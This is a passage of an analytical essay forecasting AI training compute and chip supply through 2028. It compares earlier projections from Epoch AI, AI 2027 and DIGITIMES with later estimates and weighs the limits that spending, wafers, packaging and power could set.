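If we count from the end of 2025, the newer figure moves the 80 per cent mark from late 2030 to late 2028. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was still rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending is an imperfect guide to compute, though, because the price of a given amount of computing usually falls as chips improve, but chip rents rose sharply in 2026.

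Other developers want the same chips. The five largest developers probably used about 38 per cent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If all five grew their compute fourfold a year while the world's total grew threefold, their combined share would reach 80 per cent in just over two and a half years. Long contracts also tie up much of the remaining compute, so a developer may have to buy out another customer's contract or find an owner with spare chips, as Anthropic did with SpaceX.

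Once the leaders hold most of the world's compute, either their growth must slow to the world's rate or chip production must speed up. Continued growth of fourfold a year would be extremely expensive. In 2025, hyperscalers' capital spending rose by about 70 per cent while sales of compute grew 2.7-fold, so each dollar bought roughly 1.6 times as much compute as the year before. If that improvement continued each year, fourfold growth would still require spending to rise 2.5-fold annually.

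Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, the bill would reach $2.5 trillion in 2028 and over $6 trillion in 2029, around 6 per cent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

A slowdown in chip growth would not stop progress in AI. Developers could still train new models with the compute they already had, and constant spending on chips would add to that compute for years.

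A government could raise one project's share much faster than a company could. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* describes a scenario in which the United States pools about 27 million H100e for 100 days, for an estimated 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Reaching that total would require about 65 per cent of the H100's 8-bit peak, well above what large runs usually achieve. At 35 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, the same chips would do about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still more than four times the central example.

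### Whether chips will limit growth before 2030

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is more optimistic about supply. Bengio and colleagues conclude that limits on chip production are significant but unlikely to slow the growth of training compute before 2030, provided investment lasts. At the current growth rate, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. They think chip production could support a run 100,000 times as large as GPT-4's, which leaves a tenfold margin.

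This is compatible with the market-share argument. Bengio and colleagues expect large companies to sustain their growth in the near term by taking a large fraction of the world's chips, and they cite an estimate that one company may own 10 to 40 per cent at any time. If world compute triples each year, the leaders have room to expand until about 2030. If it grows only 2.5-fold a year, some of the tenfold margin will have to come from developers putting a larger share of their chips into their biggest runs.

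The condition about investment may be the weakest part of the forecast. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with an earlier projection. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page says this spending was on course to exceed the companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would need to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep expanding, and investors can refuse to provide the money.

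Construction times may also slow growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that xAI built its first Colossus cluster exceptionally quickly. Such clusters usually take one to two years, and data centres ten times larger take one to three. If a developer waited until each cluster had proved worthwhile before building one ten times larger, its compute could grow 4.6-fold a year with an 18-month cycle, but only 2.5-fold with a 30-month cycle.

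Developers can avoid part of this delay by starting the next site before they finish the current one, and so far they seem to have done so. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest data centre has been doubling every seven months. If that trend continues, the largest site will reach about 7.4 million H100e in April 2028, enough to do the central example's run at that site alone.

### How earlier forecasts have done

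Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, used much the same method as the worked example. It assumed that one developer would have 10 to 40 per cent of the world's chips and that a run would last two to nine months. In its median forecast for 2030, a developer could devote 100 million H100e (range 20 million to 400 million) to a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The study's supply forecast has been too cautious so far. It expected production of AI chips to grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year. TSMC's packaging capacity, which then limited production, grew much faster than that in 2024 and at a rate near the top of the range in 2025. The study also estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require world production to reach about 100 million H100e by 2030, far more than factories could make at the time. On the current trend, yearly sales will pass that level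 in 2028.

The study's assumption that about 80 per cent of a developer's compute would go to training new models looks less accurate. The reasoning seems to be that a developer should use similar amounts of compute to train a model and to serve it. If each new model takes four times as much compute as the last, the developer uses four units to train the new one for every unit it uses to serve the old one. But OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers in 2025, and much of the rest went to experiments.

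AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, includes an April 2025 compute forecast with figures for each year. The table compares it with later estimates.

| Quantity | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute sold in 2025 | 11 million H100e | 13 million |
| World total at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million |
| Leading developer's average in 2025 | 1 million H100e | About 1.1 million (OpenAI) |
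| Largest run completed by mid-2025 | 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
| Largest run completed by early 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | About 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

The forecasts of supply were slightly low, while the forecasts of training runs were two to three times too high. One reason the training forecasts were too high is that AI 2027 assumed the leading developer would use 40 per cent of its compute on training runs. The last figure in the table is the LessWrong post's estimate for the largest models of 2026, but companies may have completed larger runs in secret.

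Training compute for leading language models has still grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and Grok 4 is the largest known run. Fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4 would give about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, which matches Grok 4, and 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2026, which is somewhat above the LessWrong estimate.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that developers may hold back from expensive training runs because they first use a lot of compute to find out which training methods work. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not clearly better than smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps because xAI lacked some of their methods.

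Both forecasts were also wrong about what would limit chip production. The 2024 study described wafers as unlikely to be the main constraint, and AI 2027 called a wafer shortage "very unlikely" before 2028. But by 2026 TSMC could not make enough 3-nanometre wafers. Both predictions were based on the small share of advanced wafers that AI chips used at the time, which became a poor guide once designers moved to the newest process.

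DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher with a research arm, forecast in June 2025 that a shortage of advanced packaging was relatively unlikely in 2026, because global capacity would grow by 48 per cent to 1.313 million wafers and US export rules would sharply reduce shipments to China. However, packaging did run short in 2026.

DIGITIMES's forecast of supply may have been quite good. It expected TSMC to have capacity for 88,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, 26 per cent more than a year earlier. That implies about 70,000 at the end of 2025, the midpoint of later estimates. DIGITIMES was wrong mainly about demand, as it expected Nvidia's orders to weaken but they grew strongly.

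Shortages are hard to forecast because a shortage is the difference between two large numbers. Suppose factories can package 1.3 million wafers and an analyst expects demand for 1.2 million, which would leave a small surplus. If demand turns out to be 25 per cent higher, at 1.5 million, customers will be 200,000 wafers short even though the forecast of supply was correct.

### Projections for 2027 and 2028

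AI 2027 projected a world total of 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, compared with 137 million if sales keep growing 2.5-fold. A shortage of powered buildings may keep the total below the higher figure. AI 2027 assumed that each H100e made in 2027 would need about 550 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the 83 million sold that year in the higher projection would need about 46 gigawatts.

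That is nearly twice the roughly 24 gigawatts well under construction for 2027, by SemiAnalysis's count. Chips would become scarcer than powered buildings, as SemiAnalysis suggested, only if the new chips need about half as much power as AI 2027 assumed or sales grow more slowly than the trend.

If only 24 gigawatts of capacity opens and AI 2027's power figures are right, only about 44 million of the 83 million H100e could run. World compute in use would then be about 97 million H100e in April 2028, and the training run in the central example would shrink from 1.8 × 10²⁸ to 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With 13 gigawatts, which is close to one investor's forecast, the run would be about 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A large shortfall in construction has a limited effect on the run because chips from earlier years keep working.

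Projections for 2028 depend more on spending and wafer supply. AI 2027 projected that a wafer shortage would slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year, sales of compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year. Spending could also level off or fall. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) includes an OECD scenario in which AI progress stalls by 2030, possibly because investment drops sharply.

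The table starts from 137 million H100e at the end of 2027. Where spending is the limit, it assumes that a dollar buys 30 per cent more compute each year.

| What happens in 2028 | Total at year-end, million H100e | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Sales keep growing 2.5-fold | 345 | 2.5 times |
| A wafer shortage limits sales growth to 1.7-fold | 277 | 2.0 times |
| Spending stays level | 245 | 1.8 times |
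| Spending falls by 30 per cent | 212 | 1.6 times |

A 30 per cent fall in spending would reduce sales of new compute by only 9 per cent, because better chips would make up most of the difference. A developer with 15 per cent of the world's compute could still double its own that year by raising its share to a little over 19 per cent. It would need the money while investors were pulling back, but fewer customers would be bidding against it.
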